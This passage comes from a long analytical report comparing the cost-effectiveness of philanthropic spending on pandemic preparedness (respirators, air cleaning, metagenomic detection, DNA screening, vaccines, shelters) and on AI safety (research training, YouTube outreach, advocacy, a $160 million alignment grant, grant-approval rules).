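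Buying lamps would therefore be a poor use of philanthropic money at present. Building owners would have their own reason to buy a cheap, proven system, since it would also prevent colds and flu, but they lack evidence about safety and real-world results. Founders Pledge recommends paying for safety studies, improving market incentives and encouraging large government research programmes, without committing to one wavelength.

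Snyder-Beattie also wants to test emergency methods that use existing materials. The United States produces enough triethylene glycol, a chemical used in natural gas processing, to fill all its industrial floor space with a germ-killing vapour. Trials in the 1940s found up to a 10,000-fold reduction in airborne germs, but he expects about 30-fold in a real building, where air leaks in and out. *The four pillars* estimates that $5 million to $10 million a year could produce a tested guide to protecting ordinary buildings by the end of 2027. That is a small sum for finding out whether the idea works, but it can't yet be counted as buying protection.

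### Early detection

Hospitals usually discover a new disease when patients arrive with symptoms that doctors can't explain. Metagenomic sequencing can detect one without relying on symptoms, because it reads the genetic material in a sample without looking for a particular pathogen. Coefficient funds SecureBio Detection (formerly the Nucleic Acid Observatory), which uses this method on wastewater and nasal swabs.

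The Nucleic Acid Observatory's *NAO Cost Estimate* (2024) models how much sequencing an alarm requires. Leaving out delays and the gaps between samples, the relationship is:

*reads per week = (r + β) × K ÷ (b × c)*

A read is one sequenced fragment of genetic material. K is the number of viral reads that triggers the alarm, and c is the share of people who have been infected by then. The outbreak grows at rate r, and people recover at rate β. The term b converts the share of people currently infected into the share of reads that come from the virus.

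Suppose infections double every week, people recover in about a week, and the alarm requires 100 viral sequencing reads. If 1 read in 10 million comes from the virus when 1% of people are infected, the system needs about 1.7 billion reads a week to raise the alarm by the time 1% have caught it. Raising the alarm by the time 0.1% have caught it takes 17 billion a week. Sampling more often catches outbreaks sooner, but the model includes a fixed cost for collecting and processing each sample, so more frequent sampling leaves less money for sequencing.

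The input b is the hardest to know, because viruses differ in how much genetic material reaches the sewer. Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues estimated it for 11 human viruses by combining four wastewater studies with data on how many people were infected. SecureBio's *Our Research on Wastewater Sequencing Sensitivity Now in The Lancet Microbe* explains how the team converts those estimates into sequencing costs. For the same number of new infections, influenza appears to be about a quarter as abundant in wastewater as the COVID virus, so detecting it equally early takes about four times as much sequencing.

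Swabs contain less irrelevant material than wastewater but cover far fewer people. Grimm and Bradshaw (2024), in *Investigating the Sensitivity of Pooled Swab Sampling for Pathogen Early Detection*, concluded that swabbing people outside hospitals could reliably detect unknown pathogens. Rice (2025), in *Simulating the sensitivity of swabs and wastewater*, fitted a model to paired swab and wastewater samples, then simulated growing outbreaks to estimate how many infected people each method would miss before detecting the outbreak.

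The Nucleic Acid Observatory's *Simulating Approaches to Metagenomic Pandemic Identification* compares two ways of spending about $1 million a year. Weekly wastewater monitoring spends most of the money on very deep sequencing, while daily nasal swab monitoring sequences less deeply and spends most of it on collecting swabs. If the virus sheds like the COVID virus, the swabs are about twice as sensitive. They also have a better chance of raising a very early alarm, because a single swab may happen to come from an early case whose virus would be diluted in wastewater. The team describes some inputs as rough, and the comparison covers only obviously engineered versions of known RNA viruses, which would be easier to recognise than a completely unfamiliar pathogen.

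Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that by the end of 2025 the observatory, which was sampling more than 20 American sewer systems, should be able to detect a virus before 1% of people had caught it. He called that "not very good". *The four pillars* sets a target of 0.1%, at a cost of less than about $100 million a year.

If infections double every three days, an outbreak takes about 17 days to grow from 1% of the population to half of it, and 27 days to grow from 0.1%. Each tenfold increase in sequencing therefore adds only about ten days of warning.

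### An alarm needs a response

Those extra days save lives only if officials act in time. If scientists take a week to confirm the alarm and officials take another week to act, a warning at 1% leaves three days before half the population has caught the virus, and a warning at 0.1% leaves 13. If officials take a month instead, half the population will have caught the virus before they act, even with the earlier warning.

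What officials can do in 13 days depends on what they prepared beforehand. They could deliver stockpiled respirators, but they could not design a new mask, build factories and train workers. A funder who wants to pay for detection should therefore ask who receives the alarm, what evidence would persuade them, and what they have already agreed to do. A modest grant to settle those questions could be more valuable than ten times as much sequencing.

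Snyder-Beattie tried to show how valuable a day's earlier warning could be by supposing that the United States spent half its national income fighting a catastrophe, as countries did in the Second World War. Starting a day earlier would bring forward roughly $50 billion of spending. But a government would spend that much only if it believed the warning and had something useful to buy.

Many outbreaks also don't need this kind of detection. Chinese scientists sequenced the COVID virus within two weeks of the first cluster of cases in Wuhan. Snyder-Beattie thinks that traditional surveillance will remain the better way to contain ordinary outbreaks, and that sequencing matters most for a disease that spreads widely before it makes people ill. HIV, for example, circulated for decades before doctors noticed it.

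### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make synthetic DNA can check whether an order contains dangerous sequences and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. Even if an AI system gave someone harmful advice, they would still need physical materials. Snyder-Beattie called this kind of prevention "Plan A", and most of his budget was going to prevention.

A funder can calculate how many deaths a screening service would need to prevent to justify its cost. Suppose a grant of $1.5 million, the amount that Tallinn's fund recommended for SecureDNA in 2025, keeps a service running for one year. To save lives at $5,000 each, the service has to prevent 300 deaths in expectation. Snyder-Beattie puts the chance of a biological catastrophe that kills everyone at 1% to 3% within our lifetimes. If the chance is 1% spread evenly over 50 years, one year's risk amounts to 1.6 million expected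 deaths, and the service has to reduce that risk by only 1 part in 5,300.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie's 2017 extrapolation from past terrorism gave a far lower risk, 1.4 in a million per year, or about 11,000 expected deaths a year. At that level, the service would have to remove 1/37 of the risk. A good service might manage that too, especially since screening could also prevent smaller attacks.

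Screening does little good if a dangerous customer can order from a company that doesn't screen. One-off audits have found worrying gaps, and hardly anyone tests the safeguards continuously. Better AI tools may also let people redesign sequences so that screeners miss them, though Snyder-Beattie expects checking a sequence to be easier than creating one. A funder may therefore do more good by paying for regular tests, or for work on rules that cover every supplier, than by improving software for companies that already screen. Work on such rules is a plausible gap for philanthropy to fill because a company that screens bears the cost, while everyone benefits.

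### Vaccines in a hurry

Ending the worst pandemics will probably require vaccines, but they may come too late to stop the first wave. COVID vaccines took almost a year. Governments and researchers now hope to produce a vaccine for the next pandemic in 100 days. Snyder-Beattie notes that the omicron variant infected about 80% of China's population in six weeks. Suppose officials detect a virus when 0.1% of the population is infected and cases are doubling every three days. Masks and distancing would have to lengthen the doubling time to 11 days for a 100-day vaccine to arrive before half the population is infected. The vaccine and the respirators depend on each other, so a funder can't credit each with all the lives saved and then add the totals.

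Alvea, a start-up launched in February 2022, tried to make vaccine development much faster. Its first product was a DNA COVID booster. A former colleague, commenting on *Alvea's story, wins, and challenges [unofficial]*, placed it among roughly the fastest 0.1% of drug programmes of the previous 35 years, although most of the team had little experience. But the booster produced underwhelming results in its first trial, as did the licensed Janssen vaccine that Alvea tested alongside it.

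Alvea then gave itself about four months to take a new product from the start of development to a clinical trial application. Two of its three main technologies showed early promise, but the results didn't justify a trial, so the team held off. In December 2022, as this second sprint was ending, philanthropic money became much scarcer. Alvea turned to helping other biotechnology companies, and its pilots suggested that it could, in theory, save them 12 to 15 months.

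Alvea closed in November 2023. It wrote in its announcement that it had found no path that both suited the funding environment and was compelling enough to continue. It was trying to transfer some of its vaccine technology to other companies, and had helped start Panoplia Laboratories, a non-profit for early research on medical countermeasures. The former colleague did not think the emphasis on speed caused the failure, but accepted that someone could argue otherwise.

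Alvea's own account gives both money and prospects as reasons for closing, but the order of events suggests that the technical disappointments came first. More money might have kept the company going, but it would not have made the booster work better, and Alvea's speed was of little use without a product that people needed.

A working vaccine can still fail as a business. Medicago, a Canadian company, won approval for a COVID vaccine, but its owner, Mitsubishi Chemical, closed the company because expanding production and selling the vaccine did not seem worth further investment, BioPharma Dive reported.

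Vaccine research also has richer backers than respirators do. ASPR's *The PHEMCE Ensures Effective Medical Countermeasure Coordination* (2026) describes how the US National Institutes of Health pays for early science, while another federal agency, BARDA, supports later development and sometimes buys the product. A philanthropist's vaccine grant may therefore have little counterfactual impact. The same concern applies to protective equipment, since BARDA helped pay for the design of the respirator that Snyder-Beattie recommends.

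The federal programme concentrates on a list of priority threats, so philanthropy has more room to fund methods that would work against unexpected ones. Preparing for threats one at a time is expensive. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States spent well over $1 billion on enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population, or at least $3 per person to protect against one disease.

### Shelters

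Sealed shelters are most useful against a pathogen that persists in soil, water or outdoor air, because people can't avoid it by keeping apart. The main example is mirror bacteria, which scientists have not made and which immune systems might fail to recognise. In a pandemic that spreads from person to person, most people could stay safe at home while workers wore respirators.

Finland and Switzerland already have room for all their citizens in shelters that can withstand biological and chemical threats. *The four pillars* calculates that these shelters would cover only about 0.2% of humanity, and only until the food ran out. People would also have to go outside to keep the power and water running. Its cheaper alternative is the guide to protecting ordinary buildings. According to Snyder-Beattie, about 60% of American houses have furnace fans strong enough to push air through a high-grade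 filter. But nobody has yet shown that untrained households could make such a filter work for months.

A new shelter is very poor value for a funder who counts only people alive today. Suppose one costs $100 million, holds 1,000 people and lasts 20 years, and there is a 0.4% chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone outside. The shelter then saves four people in expectation, at $25 million each. Counting future generations changes the answer. To be as cost-effective as Cotra's last dollar, the shelter has to lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 2 million. It does so if its occupants have a 1 in 8,000 chance, in such a catastrophe, of rebuilding civilisation when nobody else would have.

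That last condition is demanding, because millions of Finns and Swiss would already be in shelters. A proposal such as a memo about buying the island of Nauru for a refuge would therefore have to explain how the occupants could survive something that people in two well-prepared countries did not.

### Pricing the whole plan

*The four pillars* estimates that respirators, protected buildings and detection could provide widespread protection by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion. 80,000 Hours reports that Snyder-Beattie's team thinks its full plan, which also includes medical countermeasures, could at least halve the worst biological risks. If $1 billion halved a 1% risk of extinction, it would cost $200 billion per world saved, which is a thousand times as cost-effective as Cotra's estimate for the last dollar.

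However, that price is too low for that benefit, because the respirator budget covers only the United States and the masks protect people for 20 years at most, not a lifetime. Respirators for a billion essential workers around the world would cost $10 billion at $10 each, and 20 years of detection would cost another $2 billion. The risk over those 20 years would be 0.4%, and halving it would save an expected 16 million people alive today. The plan would then cost $750 per life saved, still well under Coefficient's global health bar. It would meet that bar even if it removed only 7.5% of the risk.

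The probability of the catastrophe matters more than any of these prices. The 2017 extrapolations from past terrorism and war together imply a risk of about 2 in a million per year, or roughly 300,000 expected deaths over 20 years. At that risk, even a plan that eliminated the threat would cost about $40,000 per life saved. A funder who finds this risk estimate more believable than 1% per lifetime, and who doesn't count future generations, should prefer projects that also help in lesser outbreaks. Air cleaning prevents some illness every winter, and respirators would be useful in another COVID, but a sealed shelter would probably go unused in both cases.

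## Which AI safety projects hold up when they are costed?

AI safety funders have few facts as concrete as the price of a respirator and the number of particles that get through it. A training course may produce ten researchers who publish thirty papers, but nobody can observe whether the papers made a catastrophe less likely. Funders therefore count things they can observe, such as researchers or papers, and hope that these counts track the risk.

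| What funders count | What the count misses |
|---|---|
| Researchers trained | Whether they would have entered the field anyway, and whether their topic matters |
| Papers and citations | Whether anyone who builds or regulates AI acts on them |
| Viewing time | Whether viewers understand the message, believe it or do anything about it |
| Meetings with officials | Whether the official had any influence or changed position |
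| Laws passed | Which group deserves the credit, and whether the law works |

A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund once suggested measuring risk reduction directly in "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million cut in the chance of catastrophe. Existing estimates can be converted to this unit. For example, Cotra's last-dollar figure of $200 trillion per world saved equals $200 million per micro-doom. But the manager has since concluded that such calculations are very hard to get right and that funders mostly have to make qualitative guesses.

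### Pricing a year of research

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, built models that measured the amount of research produced rather than its effect on risk. The unit, a quality-adjusted research year, is 2,000 hours of work done today by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The work must be on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which means making AI systems withstand inputs designed to fool them.

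Other work counts for more or less than this standard. The Center valued a professor's time at ten times a scientist's, and an engineer's or doctoral student's at a tenth. It rated research on trojans, which are harmful behaviours that someone has hidden in a model, as ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. For each participant in a programme, the model then calculates:

*research years = scientist-equivalence × ability × career total of (time on research × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI)*

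The benefit is the difference between this total with the programme and without it. In the Center's simplest example, a $200,000 programme supports ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, who would then spend 58 years working on adversarial robustness instead of something irrelevant to safety. That comes to an expected 1.16 research years per student and 11.6 in all, or 58 per million dollars.

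The full models gave these results, with two direct grants to researchers for comparison.

| Programme | Cost | Research years gained | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social event at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Workshop at the same conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Contest to detect trojans | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
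| One outstanding scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| One outstanding doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship for high-school students | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 |

The Atlas Fellowship was the largest of these programmes and ranked last, about 6,000 times less cost-effective than the social event. But the Center had not discussed its inputs with the fellowship's main organisers, and it counted only technical safety research, although Atlas mostly taught general reasoning. The Center's own summer course ranked second from last, so its models did not simply favour its own programmes.

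Most of the inputs were guesses that the Center made after "a short moment of thought" and then adjusted for consistency. Some of them strongly affect the results. If a doctoral student's time were worth half as much as a scientist's, instead of a tenth, the five-year grant to a student would match the grant to a scientist. The Center also modelled an imaginary version of the trojan contest with $15,000 less in prizes and a topic it considered more relevant, stopping AI systems from seeking power. The estimated benefit rose from 26 research years to 490, nearly all because of the Center's opinion of the topic.

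The averages are also a poor guide to what additional money would buy. Without its $75,000 of awards, the workshop would have cost $35,000 and still produced 250 research years. The first $35,000 therefore bought 7,000 research years per million dollars, and the last $75,000 bought about 1,500. The social event cost only $5,200, but a funder could not expect 29,000 research years from spending $1 million on more such events, because the same researchers would attend each time.

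### How much is later research worth?

The choice between students and professionals depends mainly on timing. The Center assumed that research loses 20% of its value for each year it is delayed, so a year of research today is worth six years of research done eight years from now. It reasoned that young fields grow exponentially, so someone who joins a field of three people can steer it in a way that someone who joins a field of 300 cannot. Critics could reply that the best safety work needs more advanced AI systems to study. If research instead became 20% more valuable each year, a year of it today would be worth less than a quarter of a year done eight years from now.

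If a student starts research in eight years and continues for 30, the career counts as 30 years with no discount, 4.1 years at a discount of 10% a year, 0.84 at 20% and 0.19 at 30%, a rate the Center also found plausible. A 30-year career that starts today counts as five years at the 20% rate. A funder who expects AI to transform the world before the student graduates should count the student's career as zero.

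These results are dated. The Center had already replaced its summer course when it published them, and its ratings of research topics reflect what seemed promising in 2023. One reader who inspected the published code could not find the tenfold ability the Center said it had assumed for its outstanding scientist. A forum writer later made a rough comparison using a separate estimate that producing one new safety researcher costs $30,000. If each researcher contributes ten quality-adjusted years, a million dollars buys 333 such years, about the same as the undergraduate stipends. If AI leaves each researcher only three useful years, the figure falls to 100.

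Nobody has established how much a year of research reduces risk. At the price of the outstanding scientist, $200 million buys about 34,000 research years. For that grant to be as cost-effective as Cotra's last dollar, those years would have to lower the chance of extinction by one in a million. That figure may be far too pessimistic, but nothing in the models can test it.

### What a dollar of attention buys

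Videos are easier to measure, since YouTube records how long people watch. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, compared ten channels by the attention they won per dollar. Marcus Abramovitch makes grants through Manifund, a funding platform, and Austin Chen works there. Their formula was:

*quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment*

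The audience weight is 1 for a random person in the world and higher for viewers with more influence or talent. Fidelity measures how well a video conveys an important message, compared with the average video by Robert Miles, a long-established AI safety YouTuber. Alignment runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the message matches what the funder wants people to hear. Costs include the market value of unpaid work, and income from advertising and sponsors is subtracted. When producers did not supply data, Abramovitch assumed viewers watched a third of each video.

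Good channels produced roughly 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. A dollar would buy 10 minutes if spent paying people the world's average wage to watch, about 8 if spent promoting a video on YouTube, and 24 if spent on a Super Bowl advertisement, after adjusting for its richer audience. Audience weights as high as 12 raise the channels' figures but not the figure for YouTube promotion. However, the advertising figures exclude production costs.

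The ranking depends on the measure. In a reply to the study, Michael Dickens recalculated the ranking by views alone, then by a score that combines views and viewing time, where 1 means average on both.

| Channel | Views per dollar | Blend of views and viewing time |
|---|---|---|
| AI in Context | 36 | 1.55 |
| AI Species | 35 | 1.52 |
| Future of Life Institute podcast | 35 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive Revolution | 23 | 1.02 |
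| Michaël Trazzi's TikTok account | 217 | 0.85 |
| The AI Risk Network | 8 | 0.46 |
| The Inside View | 7 | 0.27 |
| Robert Miles | 7 | 0.21 |
| Rational Animations | 5 | 0.16 |
| Doom Debates | 1 | 0.06 |

Dickens thought the first minute someone watches matters far more than the hundredth, which favours short clips. Abramovitch answered that hardly anyone acts on a one-minute video. Advertising rates give some support to Abramovitch's view. Drew Spartz, who makes AI Species, said advertisers pay 10 to 100 times less per view for short clips than for long videos.

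### The producers object

Trazzi, who also runs The Inside View, found that the study had counted only about a tenth of his TikTok account's viewing time. Abramovitch had asked him for the figure just before publication but received only view counts, so he estimated the viewing time. They also disagreed about cost. Trazzi counted the four weeks covered by a grant, at $2,000 a week, while Abramovitch counted all 13 weeks of work. Abramovitch was right, because otherwise any project could look cheap by not paying its staff for a while. With 13 weeks of cost and the corrected viewing time, the account scores 160 viewer minutes per dollar instead of 18.

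The value of those minutes then depends entirely on the quality weight. Abramovitch gave the TikTok clips a weight of 0.1, which yields 16 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar, worse than the Super Bowl. Trazzi gave them a weight of 1.0, which yields 160, level with good channels. He had first proposed 2.0 but halved it after a reader challenged one of his inputs. He also pointed out that the study rated his YouTube channel at a sixtieth of Miles's quality, although the channel's second most popular video was an interview with Miles.

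Miles's high audience weight came partly from an informal survey. Abramovitch asked about 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers, and all of them thought of Miles first. Most were at Mox, a workspace in San Francisco, or at a weekly social event, so they were a poor sample of the people a new video might reach. Miles objected that the study put his costs at $1 million, although he could find only about $300,000 in grants, and that it left out his popular videos for another channel, Computerphile. He estimated that it had understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12 to 15. Chen replied that the $1 million was meant to include the value of Miles's time, so part of the gap between their estimates comes from a difference in method.

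The host of Doom Debates objected that the study penalised young channels, which spend money now to win an audience later. Abramovitch declined to count future growth because every producer would predict a lot of it. Excluding growth is fair when comparing past results, but a grant pays for future videos, so a funder has to forecast their audience.

A high score does not show that a channel needs a grant. Cognitive Revolution cost about $750,000 over two years and earned $500,000. Subtracting the income triples its score, but a podcast that earns about two-thirds of its costs may have little need for a donor. Chen also disclosed that Manifund funds AI safety videos and might fund more. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* already uses a figure of about 120 viewer minutes per dollar to promote a paid three-month programme for twenty newcomers. Established channels are a misleading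 guide to what beginners will achieve, because the comparison leaves out channels that found no audience.

### Does polish pay?

Rational Animations and AI in Context were both known for expensive, polished videos. Rational Animations had spent almost $4.4 million and ranked eighth of the ten channels in the study. AI in Context, which belongs to 80,000 Hours, spent $126,000 on a single video and ranked near the top. Chen had expected cheap, quick videos to be better value and took this result as evidence against that view.

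A later account by 80,000 Hours allows a better comparison, because it covers two films that the same team made to the same standard. The first dramatised *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly overtakes humanity. The second was about the misbehaviour of Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot.

| | *AI 2027* film | Grok film |
|---|---|---|
| Cost, including staff time | About $160,000 | About $174,000 |
| Views by December 2025 | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
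| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.39 |

Both films were polished, so polish did not cause the difference between them. The subject probably explains much of it. A BBC film about *AI 2027* was also unusually successful, and another YouTuber's video on it drew eight times that channel's normal audience. Still, the second film delivered about 150 minutes of viewing per dollar before any adjustment for quality, far more than advertising would. Expensive production can evidently attract enough viewing to justify its cost, though it did not for Rational Animations.

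The effect of this attention is much less clear. 80,000 Hours guesses that an hour of watching is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website. The first film therefore cost between $0.33 and $33 per equivalent hour of reading. 80,000 Hours considers even the upper figure good value compared with its other programmes, but has not yet found a way to measure what viewers go on to do.

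Trazzi suggested counting actions instead. Siliconversations, a small channel, worked with the campaign group ControlAI on a video meant to get viewers to email their political representatives. It led to about 2,000 emails from 80,000 views, or one for every 40. Rational Animations' film with ControlAI reached 1.4 million people but reportedly produced fewer emails, or fewer than one for every 700 views. The plainer video did much better by this measure. But the measure suits videos that ask for an email, and would not count the effect of one that starts somebody on a slow change of career.

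### Research or advocacy?

None of these units can compare a research institute with a lobbying group. The Center for AI Safety acknowledged that the work of politicians and lobbyists has no value when measured in its research years, so a funder who relied on that unit would never pay for advocacy. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied the US Congress, argues that funders have a similar bias against advocacy even when they use no formula. He counted about three researchers for every advocate in American AI governance, and about four people with research backgrounds for every political advocate on grantmaking teams. He says research institutes have already produced a dozen good proposals that nobody is turning into bills.

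Green-Lowe had a direct interest in the answer. By the time he made the case in June 2025, all the main AI safety funders he approached had turned his organisation down, and it had stopped operating for lack of money. But he published their rejection letters, so readers can judge the funders' reasons.

Open Philanthropy praised the group's policy ideas but doubted its political skill and thought its lobbying record too weak. It also applied an "especially high bar" to organisations in the group's legal category, which can lobby freely but give donors fewer tax benefits. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, said it had more promising AI policy projects than its donors could fund. The Long-Term Future Fund sent a standard rejection. One of its managers separately worried that groups in Washington blur the difference between unreliable AI and AI that could wipe out humanity.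 An evaluator for Tallinn's fund admitted relying mainly on what people in Washington had said.

Open Philanthropy wrote that several advocacy groups were doing great work and that there were too few donors to support them all, so these replies don't show that funders reject advocacy in general. But if money for lobbying is so scarce that good groups miss a higher funding bar, the next dollar should do more good there than in research, unless legal or reputational drawbacks offset the difference. Open Philanthropy mentioned "heightened sensitivities" but did not say how much weight it gave them.

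The ratio of researchers to advocates is weaker evidence than Green-Lowe suggests, because it could mean either that advocacy is neglected or that a few skilled advocates can promote the work of many researchers. A rough calculation also depends on the political judgement that Open Philanthropy doubted. Green-Lowe put his group's cost to the movement at about $2 million. To be as cost-effective as Cotra's last dollar, that spending has to lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 100 million. If a good law would lower it by 1 in 10,000, the group needs to raise the law's chance of passing by only 0.01 percentage points, but clumsy lobbying could just as easily reduce that chance by the same amount.

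### Would a scoring rubric help?

Green-Lowe's remedy is a written rubric that lists the criteria for a grant and the points available for each. He used such rubrics for five years while helping to run competitions for homelessness funding. A rehousing project could earn up to eight points for supplying the flats it had promised and three for getting its clients health insurance. Independent judges scored whatever the organisers could not count, and applicants could see the final scores. He would let AI safety funders overrule a score if they wrote down why.

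Two funders have partly formalised how they choose grants. Open Philanthropy publishes criteria for AI governance grants, including track record, strategic judgement and cost-effectiveness, but weighs them "holistically". At the Long-Term Future Fund, managers score each application from −5 to +5 and fund those whose average exceeds a threshold, which had risen to 2.9. Neither system shows an applicant which weakness was decisive. One of the fund's managers told Green-Lowe that no functional fund has formal criteria, but Green-Lowe's examples from other foundations show that this is wrong. The manager also said that the fund deliberately employs people with different principles, and a single rubric would suppress some of that variety.

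Another grantmaker worried that applicants would aim for points rather than useful work. If a funder rewards meetings with Congress, a lobbying group can arrange hundreds of useless ones. Green-Lowe would add points for the quality of the meetings. Scoring quality works for a shelter, where an inspector can see whether the beds are clean, but judging the quality of a political meeting requires the expertise that the rubric was supposed to replace.

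A rubric also can't settle the choice between research and advocacy, because somebody has to choose the weights. Suppose a research institute scores 9 for ideas and 3 for political influence, and a lobbying group scores the reverse. The institute wins by 6.6 to 5.4 if ideas carry 60% of the weight, and the lobbying group wins by the same margin if influence does. But a rubric would let staff and applicants see that they were arguing about the weights. Green-Lowe estimates that a funder the size of Open Philanthropy could have good rubrics for about half a percent of its grant spending, which seems reasonable.

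He goes too far when he says that funders who can't estimate a project's value to the nearest order of magnitude should fund every plausible project in the best category, which he thinks is advocacy. Picking the best category requires the same kind of estimate.

Some of the confusion comes from judging a plan and the people behind it at the same time. In its letter, Open Philanthropy mixed its view of lobbying with its view of one lobbying group. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, judges the plan separately. It pays $10,000 for each project proposal it publishes, whether or not the author wants to run the project, and then helps find funding and a leader. A funder that worked this way could tell Green-Lowe whether it wanted a different lobbying group or none.

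### $160 million for Resolution

The largest grants in the field were growing quickly while applicants for $2 million were asking for clearer reasons. In July 2026 Resolution, a non-profit founded the month before, announced a $160 million commitment from Coefficient Giving. *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (Pirate Wires, 2026) quotes Alexander Berger calling it Coefficient's biggest technical AI safety grant yet. It is slightly more than Coefficient gave to all technical AI safety work in 2025, and more than the $100 million that another funder, Macroscopic Ventures, plans to donate this year, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*.

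Resolution works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, and wants stronger guarantees than current methods give. Its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* argues that AI is now good enough to make real progress on the theory, and that researchers can check theoretical results more reliably than they can interpret a rising test score. Resolution also believes superintelligence might arrive within a few years, and that university departments and small non-profits are too slow to keep up with the companies building it. The grant will pay for computing power and for salaries well above what non-profits usually pay, with a small part going to alignment researchers elsewhere and to infrastructure that the field shares.

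Coefficient Giving explains its grant to Resolution mostly by its confidence in the people involved. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* names Geoffrey Irving as Resolution's leader and says the funder wants to "bet big from the start" where it has high conviction. Coefficient Giving has also shortened its investigations, and Resolution's grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation.

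A quick grant decision is easier to defend if time is short. If only three years remain for useful research, taking six months over the decision instead of six weeks would use up about an eighth of that time. The longer investigation would have to make the grant about a seventh better to make up for the delay. Coefficient might have achieved that improvement just by setting clearer conditions.

The conditions Resolution describes are loose. It receives a base of $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs. These are sensible limits on idle money, but they don't measure what Resolution discovers. Its stated aim is to make progress on alignment or learn why alignment is hard, which almost any serious research programme could claim to have done. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI had a similar weakness. Resolution's announcement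 names no research result that would release the extra money or end the grant early, and no date by which it must spend the base.

It also gives no cost-effectiveness estimate, and the available benchmarks don't help much in making one. At the Center for AI Safety's price for an outstanding scientist, $160 million buys about 27,000 quality-adjusted research years. In the same models, conference parties would produce more than that for $1 million, which is a good reason not to use the models at this scale. To match the cost-effectiveness of Cotra's last dollar, the grant has to lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 1.25 million. A 1 in 1,000 chance of lowering it by a tenth of a percentage point would be enough. Anyone who takes the risk from AI seriously will probably think Resolution can meet that standard, but many smaller projects could meet it too.

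A more useful estimate would account for what Resolution's staff would otherwise be doing. Suppose the grant pays for 200 years of research at $800,000 a year, including computing power. If other employers would have paid for 60% of that work anyway, the grant adds 80 years at $2 million each. If they would have paid for only 20%, it adds 160 years at $1 million each. Coefficient could estimate that share by asking new recruits what other offers they had, long before anyone knows whether the research succeeded.

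## Who decides when grant staff and leaders disagree?

Coefficient's leaders could approve the Resolution grant in six weeks because they already had confidence in the people. A decision is harder when the programme officer is convinced and the person who releases the money is not. Karnofsky (2017), in *Projects, People and Processes*, compared several ways to handle this, using the example of an officer who wants to fund research on malaria treatments. The donor can hear the officer's case and judge the project personally, or trust the officer and pay without knowing the details. The donor can also set up a process, such as a panel that rates every proposal on the same criteria, and fund whatever scores best.

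Karnofsky objected to having donors judge each project because they usually know much less about it than the grant officer does. Officers then tend to recommend grants they can easily justify instead of the ones they think are best. Panels bring in more expertise, but applicants learn to write for the criteria, and combining many opinions leaves little room for unusual ideas. He preferred to trust people, but admitted that it is very hard to tell whom to trust and that a trusted officer might reward relationships instead of merit.

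### The 50/40/10 rule

Open Philanthropy wanted to trust its officers while still checking that they deserved it. Toner, who managed the approval procedure, describes it in *Our Grantmaking So Far*. An officer needed approval twice. Senior staff first agreed that the officer could express "strong interest" to the applicant, so that nobody would spend weeks on a hopeless proposal. The officer then settled the details and asked for final approval, which in 2017 came from Karnofsky and Cari Tuna. Sometimes another staff member questioned the case intensively but could not block the grant.

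The 50/40/10 rule, which Toner added to her account in March 2017, told leaders how much disagreement to tolerate:

- Leaders had to understand and agree with the case for at least 50% of an officer's grantmaking.
- For at least 90%, including that first half, they had to be able to easily imagine agreeing if they knew more. This left up to 40% for grants that they found plausible but not convincing.
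- The officer could use up to 10% for grants that met neither test. These "discretionary" grants went through a much shorter approval process, with basic checks that they would not create risks for Open Philanthropy.

In a $20 million portfolio, leaders would have to agree with at least $10 million of grants. Up to $8 million could go to grants they found plausible, and up to $2 million to discretionary ones. Suppose an officer proposes $11 million of grants that convince the leaders, $6 million that they find plausible, and $3 million that they see no case for. The officer is $1 million over the discretionary limit, and must either drop $1 million of these grants or explain them well enough for leaders to imagine agreeing.

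A single $5 million grant that leaders saw no case for would not fit, so the rule protected small, unusual grants better than large ones. This assumes the percentages refer to dollars, which neither Toner nor Karnofsky specified. If they refer to the number of grants, an officer who makes 40 grants could choose four freely, whatever their size.

The idea was that leaders could test an officer's judgement on the grants they understood, then rely on it for the others. This is sensible, but an officer who chooses well among grants that everyone understands may still choose badly among long shots. Leaders wouldn't learn this quickly from the discretionary grants, since even ten failed long shots are weak evidence about the odds.

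The rule also did not restrain leaders who wanted a grant that their officers doubted. It did not bind the donors either, and Good Ventures could still withdraw from whole fields, as it did in 2024.

Coefficient may no longer follow the 50/40/10 rule. Both accounts of it date from 2017, when Karnofsky described it as an experiment. He left in 2024, and Coefficient now warns readers that his article may be out of date.

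### Divided reviewers

Open Philanthropy's leaders had already faced a hard disagreement in 2016, when they considered a grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI was working on the mathematical theory of how a highly capable AI system could reason reliably. It submitted five recent results that it considered among its best. Four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) and eight outside academics reviewed most of this work. Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours studying MIRI's research agenda. Staff and advisers then spent a day discussing it.

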